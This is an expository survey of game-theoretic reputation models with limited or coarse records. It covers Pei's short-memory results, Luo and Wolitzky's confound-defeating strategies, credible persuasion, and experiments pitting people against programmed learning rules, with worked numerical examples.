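The buyers in Pei's *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* reason correctly from very little information, whereas Jehiel and Samuelson's opponents have plenty of information but reason with a simplified model. Each buyer sees how many times the seller took each action in the last K periods, but not their order, any earlier actions, or what previous buyers did. He also doesn't know how long the seller has been in business, unless it is fewer than K periods. He knows how each type of seller would act after every history, and he applies Bayes' rule to the counts.

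Pei mentions eBay, EachNet and TMall as marketplaces that publish roughly this kind of record. TMall's store ratings cover two weeks, and a buyer would need a long time to work out the order of the ratings.

### A market for customised goods

In Pei's main example, a buyer places an order. The seller supplies either standard goods (T) or goods customised to the buyer's needs (B), and the buyer either keeps the whole order (L) or returns part of it (R). Pei leaves the payoffs general, and the numbers here are one case that fits the assumptions. The seller's payoff is listed first.

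| | L (keep) | R (return part) |
|---|---|---|
| **T (standard)** | 1, −0.7 | 0.2, 0 |
| **B (customised)** | 0.7, 1 | −0.3, 0.7 |

The buyer keeps the order if the chance of getting standard goods is at most p* = 0.3. A seller known to always customise earns 0.7, and a seller nobody trusts earns 0.2. Buyers assign a small prior probability μ₀ to a commitment type who always customises.

Customising costs the seller 0.3 if the buyer keeps the order but 0.5 if he returns part of it, because goods made for one buyer are hard to sell to another. Pei's theorem requires the seller's payoffs to be strictly supermodular, meaning that, as here, a costly action costs her less the more the buyer trusts her. The product choice game used so far doesn't meet this condition, because high quality costs the firm 1 whichever product the customer buys.

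For games that do meet it, Pei proves that a sufficiently patient seller gets at least

(1 − δ^K) · (−0.3) + δ^K · 0.7

in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the value of K. This tends to her commitment payoff of 0.7 as δ tends to 1, even if each buyer sees only one past action.

### Why counting surprises no longer works

With full records, every surprise raises the seller's reputation permanently, so only a limited number of surprises can occur. When buyers see only the last K periods, each surprise drops out of the record after K periods. Suppose K is 1, the prior is 1 per cent, and buyers think that a strategic seller customises half the time at random. A buyer who sees one customised order raises the probability of the commitment type to about 2 per cent. As long as the seller keeps customising, every later buyer also sees one customised order and arrives at the same 2 per cent. Her reputation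 therefore never gets any higher, and there is no limit to how many buyers can distrust her.

Pei therefore starts from the seller's incentives. In equilibrium, these buyers can't believe the seller will behave as they fear if no sensible seller would do so.

### Spending a good record and restoring it

A record is clean if the seller customised in all of the last K periods, and a lapse is a period in which she supplies standard goods. Under Pei's no-back-loop property, a seller following her best plan never lapses from a clean record and later returns to one. The proof below is for two actions and uses K = 3 as an example, with the oldest action written first.

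Suppose some best plan contains such a loop. The seller then plays T at BBB and later reaches TBB, where she plays B and returns to BBB. Let β₀ be the probability that buyers keep the order when they see no lapses, and β₁ the probability when they see one.

The oldest action drops out of the record next period, so from both BBB and TBB, playing B leads to BBB and playing T leads to BBT. Since each action has the same future consequences at both records, only the current payoff can explain why she lapses at BBB but not at TBB. The lapse must therefore save her at least as much at BBB as at TBB. A lapse saves her 0.5 − 0.2β when buyers keep the order with probability β, so it saves her more when they trust her less. The loop therefore makes sense only if buyers trust a clean record no more than a record with one lapse (β₀ ≤ β₁).

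Now write u(B, β₁) for her payoff from customising when buyers keep the order with probability β₁, and so on. Let V be the value of her plan from TBB onwards, and V′ its value from BBT onwards. Under the plan she plays B, then T at the clean record, and then continues from BBT, so

V = (1 − δ) · u(B, β₁) + δ(1 − δ) · u(T, β₀) + δ²V′.

She could instead skip the clean record by playing T at once. This takes her to BBT one period sooner and is worth (1 − δ) · u(T, β₁) + δV′. If the plan is optimal, that can't exceed V. Using this to eliminate V′ gives

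V ≤ u(B, β₁) + δ · [u(T, β₀) − u(T, β₁)] ≤ u(B, β₁).

The second inequality holds because β₀ ≤ β₁ and she earns more when buyers trust her more.

Her other alternative is never to clean her record. She plays T at TBB, then B at BBT and BTB, which brings her back to TBB. Buyers always see exactly one lapse, so they keep the order with probability β₁. She earns u(B, β₁) in two periods out of three and the higher payoff u(T, β₁) in the third, so she averages more than u(B, β₁). But V is at most u(B, β₁), so the plan with the loop can't be her best.

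For example, if buyers keep the order half the time after one lapse, the seller earns 0.2 from customising and 0.6 from lapsing. A patient seller who lapses every three periods then averages about 0.33, while a plan with a loop could earn her at most 0.2.

The last comparison works only because the buyers can't see the order of the seller's actions, so moving the lapse within the record doesn't change what they do. A history swap relies on the same fact, but here the seller must track the order, since it determines when a lapse drops out of the record. Pei's proof also covers sellers with more than two actions. The property holds for all of the seller's best replies at every discount factor, whether or not the buyers' behaviour is part of an equilibrium.

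### From one lapse to a guaranteed payoff

A strategic seller may still lapse once from a clean record and never restore it. But a buyer who sees a clean record is unlikely to be the one who gets the standard goods, because he doesn't know the date. Pei assumes that buyers give date t the prior weight (1 − δ)δ^t, which follows from a probability of 1 − δ that the game ends after each period. From period K on, a committed seller always has a clean record, and the buyer gives this possibility a total weight of μ₀δ^K. A strategic seller lapses from a clean record on at most one date, which has a weight of at most (1 − δ)δ^K. The chance that a buyer with a clean record in front of him gets standard goods is therefore at most

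(1 − δ)(1 − μ₀)/μ₀.

With a prior of 1 per cent and δ = 0.999, this is just under 10 per cent. Buyers tolerate 30 per cent, so they all keep the order. A seller who always customises can therefore face distrust only in the first K periods, which gives the bound. Because buyers don't know the date, this setting avoids a problem that came up with full records, where each customer could expect the firm's first bad product to arrive in his own period.

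But the seller has to be very patient. With a prior of 1 per cent, δ must be above 0.997 to guarantee that buyers trust a clean record, and with a prior of 0.1 per cent it must be above 0.9997. When buyers see full records, a much smaller reputation is enough at the same δ.

The bound also falls as K grows. At δ = 0.999 it is 0.69 for K = 10, 0.60 for K = 100 and 0.07 for K = 1,000, although the seller can always get 0.2 by never customising. The bound overstates the harm from a long record. In the first K periods, a buyer who has seen only customised orders knows the seller's entire history, so the argument that counts surprises still applies. With a prior of 1 per cent and p* = 0.3, this argument shows that buyers distrust her in at most 12 periods, which raises the guarantee to about 0.69 for every K above 12.

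### When high quality costs the same either way

In the product choice game, the comparison between BBB and TBB proves nothing, because low quality always saves the firm 1. The guarantee can then fail. Suppose K is 1 and customers give a 1 per cent chance to a firm that always makes high quality. The paper's *Online Appendix* (Pei, 2023) constructs an equilibrium that works as follows with these payoffs:

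- After a bad product, customers buy generic. An ordinary firm then makes a good product about once in 98 times.
- After a good product, customers buy custom about half the time. An ordinary firm then always makes a bad one.

A customer who sees a good product thinks the firm is equally likely to be reliable or to be an ordinary firm about to exploit him, so he is willing to buy either product. The firm earns 1, as it would without a reputation. It would gain almost nothing by making good products forever, because only about half of its customers would buy custom. Customers who used fictitious play with a one-round memory got better service, because they bought custom after every good product.

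The game is exactly on the boundary of Pei's condition. After a good product, the ordinary firm is indifferent between high and low quality. If it earned 1.01 instead of 1 from a bad generic product, it would prefer to keep making good ones, and this equilibrium would disappear. The theorem would then apply and guarantee a patient firm nearly 2. If cheating instead saved the firm more when the customer trusts it than when the customer does not, the bad equilibrium would be more robust, because the firm would strictly prefer to exploit its good record. Pei also constructs low-payoff equilibria for longer records in such games.

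### Longer records, worse service

The guarantee covers the seller's payoff, which she might earn without customising very often. Pei shows that buyers are sure to get good service only if the record is short enough. If K is below a certain cutoff, a patient seller customises in almost every period in every equilibrium, and the buyers' average payoff is close to the highest possible. If K is at or above the cutoff, buyers do clearly worse in some equilibria.

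Longer records can be bad for buyers. Suppose buyers expect a strategic seller to lapse exactly once every K periods. A buyer who sees one lapse then knows that she isn't committed. But another lapse is due only if the one he sees is the oldest action in the record, and the chance of that is about 1/K. If K is large, he is very likely to get customised goods, so he keeps the order. Buyers have no interest in punishing her for what she did to someone else, so lapsing on this schedule earns her more than always customising, and the buyers' expectation is correct.

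If the seller lapses once every K periods, her record always contains one lapse. Buyers then expect another with probability 1/K and, with the payoffs above, keep the order if that is at most 0.3. When K = 3, the probability is 1/3, so buyers return part of the order and she averages (0.2 − 0.3 − 0.3)/3, or about −0.13, well below the 0.7 she would earn by customising every time. When K = 4, the probability is 1/4, so buyers keep the order and she averages 0.775. The cutoff is therefore 4. Pei's formula for it is 1/(1 − x), rounded up, where x is the lowest probability of customised goods at which a buyer keeps the order. This is 1/p* in the notation used earlier. Here x is 0.7, and 1/0.3 = 3.33 rounds up to 4.

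Longer records may allow more than one lapse per cycle. The table shows the most lapses per cycle that buyers will tolerate in equilibria of this type, along with average payoffs for a very patient seller.

| K | Lapses per K periods | Share of standard goods | Seller's payoff | Buyers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
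| 6 | 1 | 17% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 2 | 29% | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 7 | 29% | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Between K = 4 and K = 6, a longer record helps buyers a little, because the seller can still get away with only one lapse. As K grows further, the share of standard goods approaches 30 per cent, and the seller's payoff approaches her Stackelberg payoff of 0.79, which is also her limiting payoff against buyers who use fictitious play.

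To prove that nothing like this can happen below the cutoff, Pei must rule out every other pattern of lapses. He does this by tracking how often a strategic seller moves between records with different numbers of lapses. By the no-back-loop property, she hardly ever moves between a clean record and a record with one lapse, in either direction. If she spent much of her time at one lapse without cleaning her record, she would have to keep replacing the lapse that drops out, so buyers would expect standard goods with probability above about 1/K. Below the cutoff, they would then return goods. She has no reason to stay at such records when she could earn 0.7 by always customising, and no reason to bear the cost of customising at two lapses to get back to one. She therefore spends almost no time at one lapse. The same argument then rules out two lapses, three lapses and so on up to K.

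When buyers see the full record, Li and Pei's formula allows the share of customised goods in this market to fall to 59 per cent. For records of one to three periods, the share is close to 100 per cent in every equilibrium. The online appendix proves that when buyers see only counts, the lowest possible share stays above the full-record minimum by a margin that doesn't depend on K. The equilibria with the worst service therefore require buyers to react to old events or to the order of recent ones.

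Real rating windows are probably far above the cutoff, since K counts transactions. If a seller makes 1,000 sales in six months, a six-month window is short enough only if buyers require a more than 99.9 per cent chance of good service. Longer records can have the opposite effect in other markets. Pei cites a signalling model by Kaya and Roy in which longer records encourage low-quality sellers to imitate high-quality ones. The buyer's payoff in that model depends on the seller's type, whereas in Pei's model it depends only on what the seller does.

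### Records that show the order

Earlier models of limited records let buyers see the order of the seller's actions, and they produce the loops that Pei rules out. In *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics*, Liu (2011) studied customers who have to pay to see a firm's past behaviour. An opportunistic firm behaves well until even the customers who look back furthest see no bad behaviour, then exploits its reputation and starts again. In an earlier version, Liu (2006) found that all equilibria have such cycles for a wide class of games. Customers randomise over how much information to buy, but not over how they act once they have it.

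In the model of Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, all buyers see the same short record for free. A buyer who sees an old lapse followed by several good products knows that the seller is opportunistic. He may trust her anyway, because he can also see that she is rebuilding her reputation and would lose by cheating now. The risk falls on a later buyer, who can no longer see the lapse. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, which informed buyers help to inflate at the expense of uninformed ones.

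Unlike the sellers in Pei's model, these sellers save more by cheating a buyer who trusts them than by cheating one who doesn't. For such payoffs, Liu and Skrzypacz showed that a patient seller is guaranteed roughly her commitment payoff if the record is long enough, where the required length depends on the prior. The dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games* proves a similar result for a product choice game, without requiring extreme patience. If the record is long enough for the given prior, the seller gets exactly her Stackelberg payoff in every stationary equilibrium that survives small random changes to the payoffs.

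To isolate the effect of order, Pei keeps the supermodular payoffs but lets buyers see the order of the seller's actions. There is still an equilibrium in which the seller always customises and buyers always trust her. But if the record is long enough and the prior small enough, there is also another equilibrium in which both sides do worse.

The reason is easiest to see with K = 2. Suppose buyers trust TB more than BB. A seller at TB will clean her record if a lapse would take her to BT, where buyers distrust her. Once she reaches BB, she is tempted to lapse, which is why buyers doubt a clean record. Buyers who see only counts can't tell TB from BT, so they can't trust one and distrust the other. A seller at TB would then have nothing to fear from another lapse and would never clean her record.

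In Pei's equilibrium for longer records, a seller who lapses from a clean record keeps supplying standard goods until her record contains nothing else, and then customises until it is clean again. Buyers trust her only while she is rebuilding her record. A patient seller earns about 0.7 in half of the periods and 0.2 in the other half. She sometimes waits when her record is clean or contains only standard goods, but this doesn't change her average payoff. For K = 20 and the payoffs used here, Pei's equations give an average of 0.45.

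Bhaskar and Thomas studied ordered records without any commitment type and found that the seller shirks in every equilibrium that survives small changes to the payoffs. Pei explains the argument for K = 2. The records BB and TB differ only in the older action, which is about to drop out, so the seller's future is the same from either. If payoffs vary slightly at random, she can't be exactly indifferent and so behaves the same way at both records. Buyers then have no reason to treat the two records differently, so they ignore the older action. Once they do, the same reasoning applies to the newer action, and buyers ignore the record entirely.

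### Buyers who copy earlier buyers

Buyers may also know what the previous buyer did, for example because they can see a queue outside a shop. This information doesn't affect the reputation guarantee when records are full, but it can destroy the guarantee when they are limited. Pei (2022) showed in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* that if each buyer sees at least the previous buyer's choice but only the seller's last K actions, and the prior is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which a patient seller gets just her minmax payoff.

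In this equilibrium, the first buyer doesn't trust the seller, and each later buyer nearly always copies the one before him. Occasionally a buyer looks at the seller's last action instead and trusts her if it was high effort. The strategic seller always chooses high effort after a period of high effort and trust. Otherwise, she randomizes so that the overall chance of high effort is one half, which leaves buyers indifferent. A seller who always chooses high effort eventually wins buyers' trust, but it takes too long.

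How long she has to wait for buyers to trust her depends on her patience. Suppose she earns 1 from high effort with trust, −1 from high effort without it, and 0 from low effort without it. For her to be indifferent between high and low effort while buyers distrust her, high effort must lead the next buyer to start trusting her with probability (1 − δ)/δ. The average wait is then 99 periods at δ = 0.99 and 999 at δ = 0.999. Because the wait gets longer as she becomes more patient, greater patience never makes the wait worthwhile.

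Buyers in this model don't herd on distrust forever. If they see all earlier buyers' choices, a seller who always exerts high effort gets an undiscounted average of at least K/(K + 1) times her Stackelberg payoff plus 1/(K + 1) times her lowest payoff. With the payoffs above and K = 4, this bound is 0.6. She eventually does well, but her discounted payoff gives too little weight to those periods. If buyers also receive private signals of her current effort, she can secure her Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium if and only if some signal is overwhelming evidence of high effort; with weaker signals, the bad equilibrium remains.

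The construction requires buyers to see exactly what both sides did in the previous period. It fails if they see only how often each side took each action in the last K periods, where K is at least two. In 2024, Pei described the range of possible payoffs in that case as an open question.

### Errors, coarser ratings and edited records

The results still hold when the counts contain small errors. In the online appendix, each action is recorded incorrectly with a small probability ε. If ε is small enough, a version of the no-back-loop property still holds, as do the payoff guarantee and the cutoff. The guarantee and the cutoff also hold if each buyer has a small chance of seeing the exact order of actions.

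A rating system can sometimes protect buyers better by publishing less. If the seller has three or more actions, Pei finds that the safest design for buyers reports only how often she took the best one. She then gets no credit for a mediocre action, so whenever she falls short of the best she chooses the cheapest. Buyers know this and are quicker to punish a seller who has lost her reputation. Grouping the best action with the second-best has the opposite effect, because a strategic seller would then never take the best action. With only two actions, merging categories doesn't help.

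Word of mouth may be too weak to discipline sellers at all. *Essays on reputation and repeated games* also considers buyers who hear about randomly chosen past periods and are less likely to hear about older ones. If the chance of hearing about a period falls fast enough as the period gets older, a seller for whom one action is always best in the short run takes that action every time.

All of these models assume that the seller can't tamper with her record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) lets an opportunistic seller erase actions at a low cost, while an honest type always takes the commitment action and never erases anything. In every equilibrium, the opportunistic seller has an incentive to build a reputation, and once her good record is long enough, she can secure more than her commitment payoff. But if she expects to stay in the market for long enough, her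 payoff over her whole career is close to her minmax payoff, because she loses nearly as much while building the record as she later gains from it.

Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies large populations in which anonymous players meet at random and can add signals to their records or remove them. Players' ability to change their records limits how far those records can be used to reward good behaviour. For example, if players can delete signals, a record must be worth at least as much as any shorter record its owner could turn it into.

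## Opponents who see actions but not the private information behind them

Some reputations depend on when a player acts as well as how often. A country that fights whether or not anyone attacks it gives others no reason not to attack. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies a patient player who receives a private signal in each round before she acts. Each opponent plays once and sees all her past actions, in order, but none of her signals. Opponents can therefore learn how often she takes each action, but not which signal led to which action.

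### A deterrence game

Luo and Wolitzky's main example is a deterrence game. An opponent either refrains or attacks. The patient player has a detector that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives her a private signal, either quiet or alarm. She then holds back or fights, and her payoff depends on her action and the signal. Luo and Wolitzky leave the payoffs general, and the numbers here satisfy their assumptions.

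| | Quiet | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Fight** | x | 0 |

Her payoff from fighting after a quiet signal, x, lies between 0 and 1. The opponent's payoffs depend on what both of them do.

| | Refrain | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Fight** | −0.5 | 0 |

Attacking raises his payoff by 0.5 whichever action she takes, and a fight lowers it by 1.5. He refrains only if attacking raises the probability of a fight by at least 1/3. An attack raises the chance of an alarm from 10 to 90 per cent, so her rate of fighting after alarms must exceed her rate after quiet signals by at least 5/12, or about 42 percentage points.

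If she could commit to fighting exactly when the alarm sounds, he would refrain and she would get 0.9, her pure Stackelberg payoff. If she always holds back, he attacks and she gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is her minmax payoff.

Repetition alone can't raise her payoff above 0.55. Opponents can't tell whether she held back because there was no alarm or because she ignored one. To make her willing to fight after alarms, they would have to cut her later payoffs by the equivalent of 0.5 every time she held back. Even if nobody attacked, that would leave her with at most 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45.

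### Why the usual bound is empty

Suppose opponents assign a small probability to a commitment type who fights exactly when the alarm sounds. Levine and Fudenberg's bound for noisy observation assumes only that opponents come to predict her actions correctly and best-reply to some strategy that would produce those actions.

Imitating the commitment type could be the wrong strategy here. If opponents keep attacking, the alarm sounds in 90 per cent of rounds, and a player who imitates the commitment type fights equally often. A player who ignored the alarm and fought at random 90 per cent of the time would have the same record, and the right reply to her would be to attack. Opponents who believe they face such a player correctly predict how often the imitator fights, so they see no evidence against their belief and keep attacking.

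The bound therefore guarantees her only 0.1, her payoff from fighting on alarms while everyone attacks. She can get 0.55 without any reputation.

### Exchanging actions across signals

Luo and Wolitzky restore the guarantee by asking whether an ordinary player would ever fight at random. Suppose she did, against opponents who attack. In 100 rounds, she would fight after 9 of the 10 quiet signals and hold back after 9 of the 90 alarms. If she instead held back in those 9 quiet rounds and fought in those 9 alarm rounds, she would still fight 90 times, and opponents would see no difference.

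Each exchanged pair of rounds used to give her x + 0.5 and now gives her 1 + 0, a gain of 0.5 − x. The table compares three ways of fighting in 90 rounds out of 100 when opponents attack.

| Strategy | Fights after quiet (of 10) | Fights after alarm (of 90) | Her payoff if x = 0.2 | Her payoff if x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight on alarms only | 0 | 90 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Fight at random | 9 | 81 | 0.073 | 0.127 |
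| Hold back on alarms only | 10 | 80 | 0.070 | 0.130 |

When x is 0.2, fighting only on alarms is the best strategy with this frequency. An ordinary player would never fight at random, because she could do better by switching to alarms and no one would notice. Opponents who understand this and expect her to fight 90 per cent of the time must conclude that she fights on alarms, so they prefer to refrain. When x is 0.8, she gains by fighting less on alarms and more without them, and fighting only on alarms, which would deter opponents, is the worst of the three strategies for her.

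A strategy is confound-defeating if, against every reply that opponents might settle on, it gives her a strictly higher payoff than any other strategy that produces the same observed action frequencies. The replies they might settle on are those that are best replies to some strategy with those frequencies.

### The theorem

Luo and Wolitzky prove that as δ tends to 1, the patient player gets at least her commitment payoff from a strategy s* in every Nash equilibrium, provided that

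- opponents give positive prior probability to a type committed to s*,
- s* is confound-defeating,
- no other commitment type on the opponents' list produces the same action frequencies as s*, whatever plausible reply the opponents choose.

If s* is her Stackelberg strategy, she gets her Stackelberg payoff. The model also requires that each private signal can occur whatever her opponents do, and that her opponents always see enough to identify how often she takes each action. The second requirement rules out markets where customers who stay away learn nothing. In a version where clients decide whether to delegate a choice to an expert, Luo and Wolitzky assume that a client who would rather not delegate sometimes delegates anyway.

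The proof supposes that she plays s* in every round. By the entropy argument, opponents predict her action frequencies almost correctly in all but a limited number of rounds. They also learn that she isn't one of the other commitment types, which leaves only the type committed to s* and the ordinary player. Unless opponents have almost ruled out the ordinary player, that player's action frequencies must be close to those of s*. The exchange argument then implies that the ordinary player's strategy is also close to s*. Opponents therefore best-reply to a strategy close to s*, whichever of the two they think they face.

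In the deterrence game with x = 0.2 and a single commitment type, these steps give an explicit bound. The ordinary player fights after quiet signals only if she also fights after every alarm, since otherwise she could gain from an exchange. Opponents who attack must therefore expect either fights after at most 5/12 of alarms, or fights after every alarm and at least 7/12 of quiet signals. In a round with a certain attack, they predict a fight with probability at most 0.375 or at least 0.958, but a player who fights on alarms does so with probability 0.9. The smaller of the two errors is 0.031. With a prior of 1 per cent, the total error budget is 4.61, so she faces at most 148 attacks on average over the whole game. Each costs her 0.8, which gives

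her payoff ≥ 0.9 − 119 · (1 − δ).

This is 0.78 at δ = 0.999 and 0.89 at δ = 0.9999. At δ = 0.99 it is negative.

The bound is the same for every x below 0.5, even if an exchange gains her almost nothing. At x = 0.49, opponents must trust that she would rearrange her fighting for a gain of 0.01 per pair of rounds. This is a stronger requirement than in the standard reputation theorem, where opponents' beliefs about the ordinary player can be wrong as long as all opponents share them. Luo and Wolitzky note that their result requires three rounds of eliminating dominated strategies, while the classic one requires two.

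### Other committed types

The exchange argument applies only to the ordinary player. A type committed to fighting at random doesn't respond to incentives, so opponents can't use the argument to rule her out. In the deterrence game, any type who fights at random at a rate between 10 and 90 per cent violates the theorem's last condition, because some mixture of attacking and refraining would make her record match that of a player who fights on alarms.

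For such cases, Luo and Wolitzky prove a weaker bound that depends on how prominent the right type is among the committed ones. Suppose the only other commitment type fights at random nine times in ten, and let w be the prior share of the type who fights on alarms among the two. Opponents who have only these types in mind refrain if that share is above 5/12. While she fights on alarms, the share doesn't fall on average, so it stays above 5/12 in the long run with probability at least

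β = (w − 5/12) / (7/12),

or zero if this is negative. Her limit payoff is then at least 0.9β + 0.1(1 − β). This is 0.89 if w is 99 per cent and 0.76 if w is 90 per cent. Once w drops below about 75 per cent, it is less than the 0.55 she can always get.

### More signals and actions

With two signals and two actions, only one exchange is possible, but in larger games checking every pair isn't enough. Suppose three signals and three actions are arranged in a circle. She gets 0 for the action that matches the signal, 1 for the next action round the circle and −2 for the one after that. If she always matches, swapping any two actions changes her total by 1 − 2 = −1, but switching to the next action for every signal raises it by 3.

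The full test is strict cyclical monotonicity. A player's strategy passes if her total payoff falls whenever actions are reassigned around a cycle of the signal-action pairs that the strategy uses. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a strategy is confound-defeating if and only if it passes this test against every reply that opponents might settle on.

The same condition appears in optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to move goods from sources to destinations. Here the sources are signals and the destinations are actions. The frequencies of both are fixed, and the problem is to match them so that she earns as much as possible. A confound-defeating strategy is the only solution. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) describes cyclical monotonicity as a condition on the pairs that a matching uses, so it doesn't depend on how common each signal is. This is useful in the deterrence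 game because the opponents determine how often the alarm sounds.

The test is much simpler if her payoffs are strictly supermodular in signals and actions. This means that both can be ranked so that a higher signal always makes a higher action relatively more attractive. A strategy is then confound-defeating if and only if it is monotone, that is, if she never takes a lower action after a higher signal. (In Pei's model of short records, supermodularity concerned her action and the buyer's trust.)

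In the deterrence game, fighting lowers her payoff by 1 − x after a quiet signal and by 0.5 after an alarm. If x is 0.2, fighting after a quiet signal lowers her payoff by 0.8, so fighting is relatively more attractive after an alarm and the deterrent strategy is monotone. If x is 0.8, the loss after a quiet signal is only 0.2, so fighting is relatively more attractive after a quiet signal and the deterrent strategy is not monotone. If x is 0.5, no strategy that uses different actions after the two signals can pass, because swapping the actions between signals would not change her payoff.

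Luo and Wolitzky also apply the test to a seafood restaurant. The chef sees whether the day's catch is good, which it is half the time, and decides whether to cook with care. Customers want good fish that is carefully cooked, but they know only how often the chef has taken care in the past. A chef who takes care only when the fish is good has the same record as one who decides by tossing a coin, but customers would trust only the former. If taking care reduces the chef's payoff more with bad fish than with good fish, whether or not customers trust the restaurant, a patient chef gets the pure Stackelberg payoff of 1.5. If it reduces the payoff less with bad fish in both cases, the chef's payoff is close to the minmax payoff of 0 when the prior probability of commitment is small. If the comparison depends on whether customers trust the restaurant, neither result applies.

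### When the test fails

With x = 0.8, the patient player's reputation is nearly worthless, although her minmax and pure Stackelberg payoffs are the same as with x = 0.2. An ordinary player now fights at least as often after quiet signals as after alarms. Opponents therefore refrain only if they give the commitment type a probability of at least 5/12. An ordinary player's own actions can't be expected to raise her reputation, and from a prior of 1 per cent, the chance that it is this high in any given round is at most 1.4 per cent. In all other cases opponents attack and she gets at most 0.55. When they refrain, she gets at most 0.95, so

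her payoff ≤ 0.55 + 0.014 × 0.4 ≈ 0.556

in every equilibrium, at every discount factor. She can't escape by imitating the commitment type for long enough, because her opponents would go on believing that she was fighting for the wrong reasons.

This limit holds only if opponents initially think she is unlikely to be committed to fighting on alarms. If they thought it very likely, they would refrain at first. Luo and Wolitzky's general ceiling also requires that she is almost certainly an ordinary player. In that case, if her ranking of matchings doesn't depend on the opponent's simultaneous reply, her payoff can't noticeably exceed the best commitment payoff from strategies that leave no profitable exchange.

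The ceiling is also informative when the test is passed. With x = 0.2, the best such strategy is to hold back after quiet signals and fight after just over 5/12 of alarms, which still deters attacks and gives her up to 0.929. This is her Stackelberg payoff when she can commit to mixing. She therefore can't earn more against opponents who can't see her signals than she could by announcing a strategy, although she can against opponents who use fictitious play.

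### Messages that cost nothing

A swap that leaves the frequency of each message unchanged can also undermine a promise in a game played only once. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) considers a sender whose audience sees how often she sends each message, but not how she chooses them. Suppose a car dealer has 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, and a buyer will take a car if it has at least an even chance of being good. The dealer would like to promise to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. But she gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. If she fails a good car and passes a bad one in its place, she gains 1, and the share of passes stays at 60 per cent. Buyers foresee this, so they don't trust a pass.

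A school that grades students in the same proportions has the opposite incentive if its payoff is 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing a weak one and 0 for an unplaced student. The same exchange would lower its payoff by 1, so employers can believe its grades.

Lin and Liu match the true state with the audience's reply, while Luo and Wolitzky match it with the patient player's own action. Lin and Liu also require only that no exchange is profitable, whereas Luo and Wolitzky require every exchange to cause a strict loss. If the sender cares only about the reply, no exchange changes the sender's payoff. Every disclosure policy then passes Lin and Liu's test, but any policy that uses different messages for different states fails Luo and Wolitzky's.

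Luo and Wolitzky suggest adding a small penalty for lying. Suppose a prosecutor wants convictions whatever the truth, but recommending that a judge convict an innocent defendant slightly lowers the prosecutor's payoff. This penalty lets a patient prosecutor secure almost the full commitment payoff, even though judges never learn who was guilty. The approach works for any policy that is monotone under some ranking of states and recommendations, but some optimal policies are not monotone under any ranking.

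### Exchanges across signals and over time

The history swap moves actions between rounds, so it works only against an opponent who ignores their order. An exchange across signals happens within a single round, before the player knows which signal she will get. It changes what she would do after each signal but not the probability of any visible action. Every possible future record therefore remains exactly as likely as before, and even an opponent who tracks the order of her actions cannot detect the exchange.

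A history swap helps the patient player find her best plan, while an exchange across signals lets sophisticated opponents work out which strategies an ordinary player would never use. This can help the patient player by ruling out the harmful explanation of her record.

The order of actions can matter again if the private information persists between rounds. Jain's *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) studies a sender who never learns how the receiver responded. If the states are independent over time, no statistical test can detect a change in her strategy that preserves the frequency of each message. If the states are correlated, the sequence of messages should show a matching pattern, so a receiver who looks at more than the frequencies can detect some of these changes.

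## Experiments on exploiting and being exploited by frequency learners

To exploit a frequency learner, a patient player has to work out the learner's rule and plan many rounds ahead. Some experimenters test whether people can do this by having them play against computers that follow a known learning rule. Others have people play each other, to see whether they learn from action frequencies and whether anyone exploits those who do.

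### People against programmed learners

In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), 681 people each played a firm competing with a computer for 40 rounds. Both firms choose a quantity at the same time. The price is 109 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 1, so a firm that makes q₁ while its rival makes q₂ earns (108 − q₁ − q₂) · q₁. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 36 and earns 1,296. If a firm could commit to making 54, its rival's best reply would be to make 27, and the committed firm would earn 1,458.

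The players knew that the computer followed a fixed rule but not which one. The five rules included fictitious play and best-replying to the player's last quantity. Most players played online for a place on a high-score list, while 50 played in a laboratory and earned about €10 each.

People got the fictitious-play computer to produce less than they did. Online, they made 46 units on average and the computer made 32, while in the laboratory the averages were 41 and 34. But first-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit on average, and only those who came back for another game earned more.

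People gained an edge almost immediately against the computer that replied to their last quantity. Fictitious play is harder to exploit because it replies to the average of all past quantities. Suppose a player produces 36 units for the first ten rounds of a 40-round game and then switches to 54. Against the first computer, she earns 972 in the round when she switches and 1,458 in every later round. Against fictitious play, the ten early rounds hold the average down, so for twenty rounds she earns less than the 1,296 per round she would have earned by staying at 36. The remaining ten rounds are too few to recover the loss.

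Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who foresees the computer's next quantity exactly and best-replies to it, but never thinks further ahead. Returning players beat this benchmark against three of the five rules, which required influencing the computer's later choices, but not against fictitious play. One returning player found a repeating cycle of four quantities that earns 1,520 points a round against the computer that best-replies to the player's last quantity, two points below the best possible cycle. Only the rule that copied whichever firm had just earned more outperformed its human opponents.

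Part of the aggression came from the lack of money at stake. Laboratory players produced 42 units on average across all five rules, and online players produced 49. Another laboratory group, which received a fixed €10, produced 48.

Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, used a competitive game with two actions per player. Its only equilibrium is mixed, with each player using one action a third of the time and both roles earning the same. The highest prize, 100 points, is attached to the action Player 1 uses more often in equilibrium, but to the action Player 2 uses less often. Seventy-six students played 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against a more strategic program, which also accounted for the effect of its own past actions on the human's next move.

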